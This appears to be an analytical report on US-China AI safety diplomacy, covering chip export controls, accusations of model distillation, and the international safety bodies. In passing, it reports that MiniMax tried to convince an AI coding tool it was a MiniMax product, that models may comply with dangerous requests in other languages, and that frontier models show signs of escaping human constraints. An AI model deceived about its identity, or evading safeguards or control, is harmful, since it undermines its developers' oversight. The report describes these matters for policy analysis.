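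China's arrangements are no simpler. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but has no staff able to assess an AI model and cannot give orders to the internet regulator, the industry ministry or the armed forces. The nearest Chinese equivalent of the American testing centre is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes. Some members test models, but the network itself does not. American officials have trouble working out whom to negotiate with. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thinks the Communist Party may be ready to create a "leading group" on AI, a type of body it often uses to bring several agencies under one authority.

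The bureaucratic explanation accounts well for the missing details. A government can name a duty officer without trusting its rival, so mistrust is a poor explanation for the silence about who staffs the channel. The bureaucratic explanation also fits the confusion of early September, when the Treasury and Chen's sources gave different months for the same meeting and it was unclear who would lead for China.

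Mistrust and authority scattered among many agencies have not prevented the same governments from holding economic talks. They had held eight rounds by September 2026, and their new Board of Trade began work in the week of the White House summit. When both governments badly want a result, they find people to negotiate it. The comparison is imperfect because AI is newer than trade and no ministry on either side has decades of experience with it, but it suggests that weak institutions partly reflect how much each government wants from the talks.

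Mistrust also helps to keep the institutions weak by keeping out people whose absence Asia Society regrets. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has some of China's best testers, but the United States put it on an export blacklist in 2025, so inviting it would be awkward. The American testing centre's evaluations of Chinese models have sometimes become political, so Beijing may not welcome the centre as a partner. Chinese researchers say that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily interpret as a request for American technology. American officials also suspect that China sends spies to unofficial meetings of experts.

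Time may help to separate the two explanations. Asia Society expects the governments to need at least one or two years to set up a working arrangement, probably with technical exchanges between expert bodies, political oversight and a few narrow confidence-building measures. Staffing the incident channel and agreeing on a short list of reportable events would expose no secrets and require no inspectors. If the agencies settle their responsibilities and the channel still has no staff and no list, lack of capacity will no longer be a good explanation.

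## The dispute over chips and copied models

The US Treasury leads the American side of the AI dialogue. It also wrote the latest limits on China's access to American AI chips, together with the National Security Council, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. The limits took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. An American official can see both the dialogue and the limits as protection against dangerous AI, but China's commerce ministry saw the limits as departing from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened to retaliate.

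### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began using export controls to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Leading AI models need a great deal of compute, meaning both the processing used to train or run them and the chips that do it. Chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold because they are physical goods and very few companies can make the best ones, whereas software can cross a border unnoticed. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute for leading models, whether for military or civilian use.

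Since then American officials have closed some gaps and opened others. In November 2023 they began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China or with a parent company there, wherever the chips were delivered, so a Chinese company could no longer get around the rules by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricted exports of the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model.) Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it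 would not enforce the rule.

Trump's officials have also suspended controls in exchange for trade concessions. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Six weeks later it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics.

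The H200 is a powerful Nvidia chip, though no longer the company's best. After meeting Xi in late 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for it case by case instead of refusing them by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A seller may ship China at most half as many of the chips as it has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Nvidia also had to route the chips through the United States so the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, which infuriated those in Washington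 who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories compute.

The tariff is hard to reconcile with the security argument. Paying 25 percent more for the H200 doesn't make it safer in Chinese hands, and if it isn't dangerous there, the earlier ban looks like protection of American business. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, offered another reason to allow sales, arguing that giving up the Chinese market hurts the United States. But a Chinese official who suspects that the United States uses the word "security" loosely would see the tariff as evidence.

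The sales did not last. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more Chinese buyers had licences but that Nvidia had delivered almost nothing, because both governments were still scrutinising the trade. Beijing worries that American chips contain hidden functions. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 17 November Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia had no plans for more, without giving a reason.

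Kress spoke the day after the Commerce Department announced the new limits, which mainly concern renting chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can still use those in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading companies use for a training run. Data centres that work as one system count jointly towards the threshold. Operators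 already serving Chinese customers above it have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. In one recent case, investigators are looking into whether Megaspeed, a company that arranged a reported $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, let some of the chips reach China, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

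Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents.

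Guo is right about the reach of the rule, since it governs what a Malaysian landlord may rent to a Chinese tenant. The complaint about the presidents' consensus is weaker. The two governments made no promise on chips in what they published about AI in September, so the ministry was probably appealing to the spirit of the summits. But the stated American purpose gives China reason for concern. Even the January rule, which loosened the controls on chip sales to China, cites the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

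This dispute is an example of the security dilemma that Jervis described. American officials see each new rule as closing a loophole in an earlier one, while Chinese officials see restrictions that began with shipments to China expanding to cover Chinese companies abroad and the foreigners who do business with them.

### The distillation charges

Chinese companies can also make up for scarce chips by learning from American models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a great many questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The developer never gets the stronger model's weights, but the weaker model can acquire skills that would have cost much more to develop from scratch. Answers that include written-out reasoning are especially valuable because they show the steps as well as the result. Distillation therefore makes limits on China's compute much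 less effective at preserving an American lead.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies got past geographic blocks through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. According to the agencies, MiniMax also tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

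Much of this is specific enough to be credible. The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. American companies had made similar accusations before. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories.

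The details about DeepSeek are less convincing. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled a list of American models to train its own V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published R1 in January 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models could explain part of the mismatch, but not how anyone could have copied a September release by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and modify for free. These mistakes suggest that someone assembled the lists carelessly, but they don't clear the companies.

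The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, also goes beyond the public evidence. EconoTimes points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much of China's AI progress depends on distillation. Even a developer that extracted billions of tokens could owe most of its success to its own engineers.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both rejected the charges. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning urged the United States not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. She also said she had not read the reports in question, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charges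 groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The ministry is right about the technique, which the American agencies themselves call legitimate and useful. The agencies object to how the companies got access. Neither ministry's reported reply dealt with the transfer stations or the shared subscriptions, and the defense that everyone does it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the companies did the work themselves.

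The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not accuse Beijing of ordering them. That phrase may be the most important part of the charge for a joint institution. If Beijing knew and did nothing, Americans will ask whether it would do any more to stop a company from breaking a safety agreement, and if it did not know, they will ask whether it is able to stop one.

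The dispute also makes joint testing harder. A safety tester sends a model thousands of difficult questions and records how it reasons, which is also what a distiller does. The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to spoil the data. A Chinese laboratory testing an American model for dangerous abilities might trigger the same defence and unknowingly publish wrong results.

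### Trading chips for safety

Beijing wants looser chip controls and Washington wants safer Chinese models, so a trade seems possible in which the United States sells China better chips and China promises stronger safety measures. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* found American specialists split between those who think safety talks require looser controls and those who would keep or tighten them.

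The case for loosening is stronger if the controls don't work. The writer Sebastian Mallaby visited four Chinese cities and concluded that the race is already tied, partly because Chinese companies rent compute abroad. *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), a summary of his New York Times article, reports his view that chip bans are the wrong place to fight and that Washington should work with Beijing on safety. On this view, the United States would be giving up something that is already losing its value. But Mallaby wrote in April, and the November rule is meant to close the rental market he described. If it succeeds, the controls will be worth more, both as a restraint and as something to trade.

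Chips might also help enforce an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state stays honest because it would lose a continuing reward if caught cheating. The United States could deliver chips in instalments and stop if China broke its promises. But chips, unlike most rewards, would increase the gain from cheating, because those already delivered would keep working after deliveries stopped. China could collect them for two years and then use them all for a secret training run. Jervis's warning about rewards that leave the other side better able to threaten later fits this trade closely, so a reward such as soybeans would be safer.

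Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment reject loosening chip controls in exchange for cooperation on AI safety. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote on the eve of the Beijing summit that the United States should refuse "chips for safety" as it had in 2024. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that because nobody yet knows how to keep advanced AI safe, progress depends on people who want to solve the problem and will keep working on it as the technology changes. A government that treats safety as a "half-hearted concession" to a foreign rival won't make that effort. Sheehan would have the United States leave the talks if Chinese officials come only to get the controls loosened.

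Sheehan's objection is persuasive for research and testing, where a reluctant partner can do the minimum and nobody can prove it, but less so for limits that an outsider can check. A government can keep a training run below a certain size without being enthusiastic about it, just as it can keep its missiles below a certain number. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, which makes his objection stronger today than it might be once better verification methods exist.

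If the United States offered chips for precautions that China would have taken anyway, it could also give Chinese officials a reason to hold back the next precaution until they were offered something in return. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, has a similar suspicion. He told Domino Theory that China sees America's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions and close the gap. He would combine a narrow safety dialogue with tighter controls.

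China would also have reason for doubt. The United States approved H200 sales in January, but Nvidia had delivered almost none by July and had stopped shipping them by mid-November. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably refuse lasting restrictions in return for chips that a new rule or a new president could cut off.

Writing for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping export controls out of the safety talks altogether. China could not demand chips in exchange for discussing testing, and the United States could not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. In particular, they warn against pressing China to give up open models, which anyone can download and which are central to China's strategy for spreading its technology. Beijing would see this as a trade restriction disguised as a safety measure, especially since Washington encourages open models at home.

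People may be unable to separate AI safety from the dispute over chips and copied models. An American who met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in China to discuss AI risk wrote in Townhall (2026) that they all raised the same complaints, first about export controls and then about limits on remote computing. The governments have still kept the subjects separate in their formal agreements. They agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel less than three weeks after the distillation charges, and on the day the November rule took effect, they agreed on the role of humans in military decisions. These agreements required little of either government. A limit on training would affect the same chips that the export controls cover, so negotiators would probably have to discuss both together.

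### Who should lead

Amodei supports the controls because of what he thinks China would do with a lead. His January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, describes two futures in which AI surpasses nearly all humans at nearly everything. In the first, China cannot get millions of chips, and only the United States and its allies have such systems, at least for a while. In the second, China gets the chips and both sides have such systems. Amodei feared that China would then devote more of its talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead in far more than AI. He added that a temporary American lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI.

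Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 gave the lead another purpose. A country that is well ahead can stop to make its systems safer without being overtaken, but one that is only just ahead may not risk it. This argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety, which the export rules don't require. Amodei also has a commercial interest, because his company competes with the Chinese laboratories that it accuses of copying Claude. He is still right that the Chinese government is authoritarian and would control whatever its companies built.

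A common Chinese reply is that the real obstacle is American "zero-sum" thinking, which treats any gain for one side as a loss for the other and so leaves nothing to cooperate about. This describes Trump's remarks about the nation that "wins" at AI better than it describes the views of Amodei, who wants cooperation on shared dangers along with the controls. But if a lead could become permanent, as Amodei believes, the contest for it is close to zero-sum, and Chinese officials have little reason to help the United States keep it.

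Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that trying to gain security through technological advantage makes both sides less secure. The past four years partly support this. American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to design their own chips, rent compute abroad and distil American models, and the United States has responded to the renting with another rule. Each Chinese chip that replaces an American one also reduces the leverage the controls were meant to provide. But Beijing was working towards self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, so it would probably have pursued some of this without the controls. Acting on Cai's argument would also be difficult for Washington, which would have to give up part of its advantage before it knew whether China would respond in kind.

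### Whether either government means it

Each government suspects that the other talks about safety for tactical reasons. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that American diplomats remember China breaking off climate talks in 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, while some in China fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets.

Officials' statements to each other at summits can't settle the matter, so it is more useful to look at what each government does at home, where it has less to gain by impressing its rival.

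Sheehan writes that over four years China introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models. The early rules were mainly about controlling information online, so they reflect censorship more than fear of dangerous machines. More recent rules cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and regulators have begun to develop safeguards for AI agents. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which built its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results resembled his company's.

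In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The journal's main readers are Party officials, which makes the essay harder to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. The motive could still be tactical, because American companies build most of the frontier models and would lose the most from a general slowdown. The essay also doesn't commit the government to anything, so a rule that delayed a leading Chinese model on safety grounds would be much better evidence that the concern is sincere.

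In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the United States ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable but kept Mythos 5 for approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Officials were willing to interrupt a leading company's business, so they evidently take the danger seriously. But Beijing would find it hard to admire the export control they chose, because it left approved Americans with access while excluding foreigners, including people in China who might have used the model to repair their own software.

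In October Washington also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry replied that Chinese companies provide safe and reliable services (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The order may reflect real security concerns, but it also takes customers away from Chinese competitors.

Sheehan suggests that dialogue can give American officials some confidence in China's understanding of a given risk, though not in its intentions. They cannot take it on trust that their counterparts are testing for the danger, but over the course of a dialogue they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about it. Sheehan would even share some safety techniques with an adversary, such as one that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

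The evidence makes it hard to argue that either government is only pretending to worry, but sincere worry doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. A government that believes AI could escape control, or give its owner decisive power, has good reason to want safety rules and equally good reason to keep the technology from a rival it considers reckless. Amodei wants both, and an official in Beijing who believed the Qiushi essay might too.

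## Separate international bodies

The United States and China both take part in international work on AI safety, but rarely in the same bodies. Mistrust between them explains some of this, but not why the United States has also refused agreements that don't involve China. The simpler explanation for those refusals is that the Trump administration objects to international rules on AI, whoever writes them.

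### The summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China against the wishes of some in his party because he thought no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

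The division began on the summit's second day, when ten countries and the EU met the leading AI companies and backed a plan for governments to test models before release. China had helped to declare the danger but was not included in this first practical step against it. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models and study their dangers. Chinese officials attended the ministers' session but did not sign its statement.

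The two countries reversed positions at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States and Britain declined. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. He also warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, the only one of the two complaints that relates to mistrust of China.

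Both governments endorsed the voluntary declaration of the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Both also signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, shortly before their September talks. Domino Theory reported that these principles discourage AI-specific laws and ask countries to rely on existing rules except for "novel considerations". China already has specific rules for algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, so unless it considers all of these novel, the principles require very little of those who sign them.

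### The network of safety institutes

The network's first members were the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had supported the idea in Seoul but did not join. Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that China had no official national institute to send when the members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

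Nobody outside the governments seems to know why China did not take part. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists several guesses. Chinese agencies may have been slow to agree on an unfamiliar kind of institution, the organisers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. All three could be true, since a government that expects to be refused has little reason to hurry through the bureaucratic work of applying. Li and Li (2024) objected in *Can't leave China out of AI*, published in China Daily, that a country so important to the technology should help set its norms.

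The members have run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a trial run on a single model before the San Francisco meeting. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and an institute that tests only in English would miss this. The third dealt with AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

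The United States led the first test, but the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it among the participants in the second, nor does UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* list it for the third. The United States is still a member of the network. Mistrust of China can hardly explain its absence, because China did not take part either.

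In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex focused on the dropped word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The Trump administration had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier, so the new name probably made American membership easier to defend at home.

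The network completed its first guidance in 2026, around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance covers how independent testers should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In a companion article, Canada's institute recommends that testers be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Chinese laboratories can use the published part as well as anyone. But China misses the discussion of what to measure, as well as the withheld data, which Washington would probably have kept from it anyway.

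### China's safety association

In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the Chinese equivalent of the foreign institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reported that the association has no secretariat or executive body, and expected its main job to be representing China in talks with those institutes. In that role, it would give the institutes a Chinese body to invite.

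In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that closely follow those made by companies worldwide in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association reissued the commitments in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, but that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. Chinese and Western companies have therefore made much the same promises separately. These promises don't ensure compliance, and the association evidently couldn't get DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI company, to renew its own.

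### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. He warned the delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

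Eight more countries have signed since, bringing the total to 37. The full list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa and Iran, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. Most members have little AI capability of their own.

WAICO's Council makes its decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit observers, including states that are not members. WAICO's priorities are to train people and spread AI in developing countries, match AI suppliers with users, and support the UN's work. None of this restricts what anyone may build, and the reported terms include no power to test a model or enter a data centre. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it.

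Chinese scholars present WAICO as a way to give poorer countries a voice. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries among the results of the 2026 conference. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Both could happen, since a country that gets its models, engineers' training and technical standards from one supplier may be better off but find it hard to leave. However, the Western bodies had offered these countries few alternatives, as Kenya is the only African member of the safety-institute network.

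Kenya also belongs to WAICO, which shows that countries other than the two rivals do not have to pick a side.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. They summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. They may not deal with military uses, the subject on which the US and Chinese governments trust each other least. The resolution set the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

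The consensus did not last. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, 117 countries in the General Assembly, including China and most American allies, approved a list of panel members with two Americans and two Chinese on it. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it.

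An American diplomat called the panel an overreach and warned that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, so mistrust of China played some part in the decision. But the panel can only write reports, and China has no more seats on it than the United States, so a government worried only about Chinese influence could have voted for it at very little risk.

### The Paris Call

In September 2026 a group of leaders, mostly from middle-sized countries, decided to pursue AI controls without waiting for the United States or China. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Carney had proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

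The resulting statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution would be closer to an inspection body than anything the United States or China has proposed. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the call, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa signed it despite being founding members of WAICO. The United States and China did not sign.

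President Emmanuel Macron of France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Bessent took part in the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the governments and no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI.

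The companies promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. They will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives the company being tested considerable discretion. The signatories also want to share warnings of serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a standing mechanism for doing so would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

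Even the wording on verification differed between versions. The French and Dutch texts list it among the matters that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not. No version explains who would verify what.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi had also asked for shared governance rules and technical standards in July. However, according to China's account, Trump also called for the two countries to work together on "super intelligence".

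Xi's position sounds more favourable to joint institutions, but he risks little by taking it. As long as Washington blocks global rules, Beijing can recommend them without having to decide whether to accept inspectors. China also has many supporters in bodies where every country has a vote. To Trump, common rules look like a limit on the United States, which leads at the frontier. A deal between the two governments alone avoids both problems, which may be why they have their own dialogue but still share no multilateral institution with any power over AI.

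| Agreement or body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Safety-institute network, 2024 | Member | Not a member |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Vote on UN panel members, 2026 | Against | For |
| WAICO, 2026 | Not a member | Founding member |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

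### Inclusive bodies and like-minded groups

Anyone designing a new body has to decide whether to include both the United States and China from the start or begin with governments that already agree and let others join later.

The best reason to include both countries is that dangers from AI cross borders, so safety tests in ten careful countries do little about a system that escapes from a laboratory in an eleventh. A government that had no say in a set of rules will also suspect that those who wrote them did so for their own benefit, and may start a rival body. Asia Times (2026) quotes Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist who thinks the United States wants global AI rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage. This is an odd description of American policy, since Trump has refused nearly all such rules, but someone whose country was left out of the network might well believe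 it.

However, a body that needs every member's consent can agree only on what its least willing member will accept. The United States and China both signed the Carolina Principles, for example, but the principles require almost nothing of them. Invited countries may also stay away, as the United States did at the UN.

A group of like-minded countries can do more than one that includes rivals. Its members can share test results that would be dangerous in a rival's hands, and they can agree on documents without long disputes over wording. Once they have a working standard, outsiders may find it easier to adopt than to replace. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a precedent. The G7 countries formed it in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. The Soviet Union had been their main worry, but Russia, its successor, joined in 1995.

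China applied to join the same regime in 2004, and the members did not admit it. Beijing therefore has reason to doubt a promise that others may join later. A group that intends to admit others would need to publish its entry conditions in advance and base them on conduct, such as submitting models to an agreed test, so that a candidate could meet them without first becoming an ally.

The Paris Call has a different weakness, because its like-minded group also lacks the United States. It still has some leverage, since leading American companies signed and the Netherlands and Japan are home to companies that make machines advanced chip factories need. But OpenAI or Anthropic can decide how far to honor its signature unless a government turns the promise into law, and no Chinese developer signed.

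The two approaches can be combined. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* considers both a tiered structure for the network and the possible inclusion of China. China could, for instance, join work on the statistics of testing while a smaller group handled tests for cyberattacks. Britain plans to proceed in stages. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), it wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, which would put the work of a like-minded group before a forum that includes both the United States and China.

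Tiers suit research and testing methods, where leaving a country out of the inner tier does not defeat the purpose. They suit a limit on AI development much less well. If the limit doesn't bind both the United States and China, whichever accepts it will fear that the other is racing ahead, and agreement among thirty other countries will do little to ease that fear.

### Work that does not need trust

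The Bletchley summit also produced the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Governments nominate advisers, who may comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say. The United States and China both took part in the first full edition, in January 2025. China backed the second, in February 2026, but the United States did not.

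The report came out anyway. It draws on published research, so no government has to open its laboratories to outsiders, and readers who suspect bias can look up the studies. It recommends no policies, so supporting it commits nobody to restraint. Relying on published research also means that it cannot cover a dangerous result that a company keeps secret, and its writers cannot check whether either government keeps an agreement. But officials who disagree about what to do can at least start from the same account of the danger. The UN panel can do similar work with a mandate from nearly every country, and its American members can take part whatever their government thinks of it.

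The safety-institute network can keep publishing methods that laboratories in either country can try. China's association can give foreign institutes a contact and publish its members' test results for Chinese models. The Paris Call's signatories plan a public repository of test methods and non-sensitive results, and they can open secure channels for whistleblowers without approval from Beijing or Washington.

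WAICO may be able to reach countries that the other bodies can't. Many of its members are likely to rely on Chinese models that anyone can download, and few have the staff to test them. WAICO could use the network's published guidance to train officials to run safety tests and report failures. Kenya, which belongs to both, could suggest this. American officials could benefit without trusting WAICO. If a ministry in Nairobi reported that a model helped its testers break into a power company's computers, American officials could download the same model and repeat the test.

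## Exchanges between scientists

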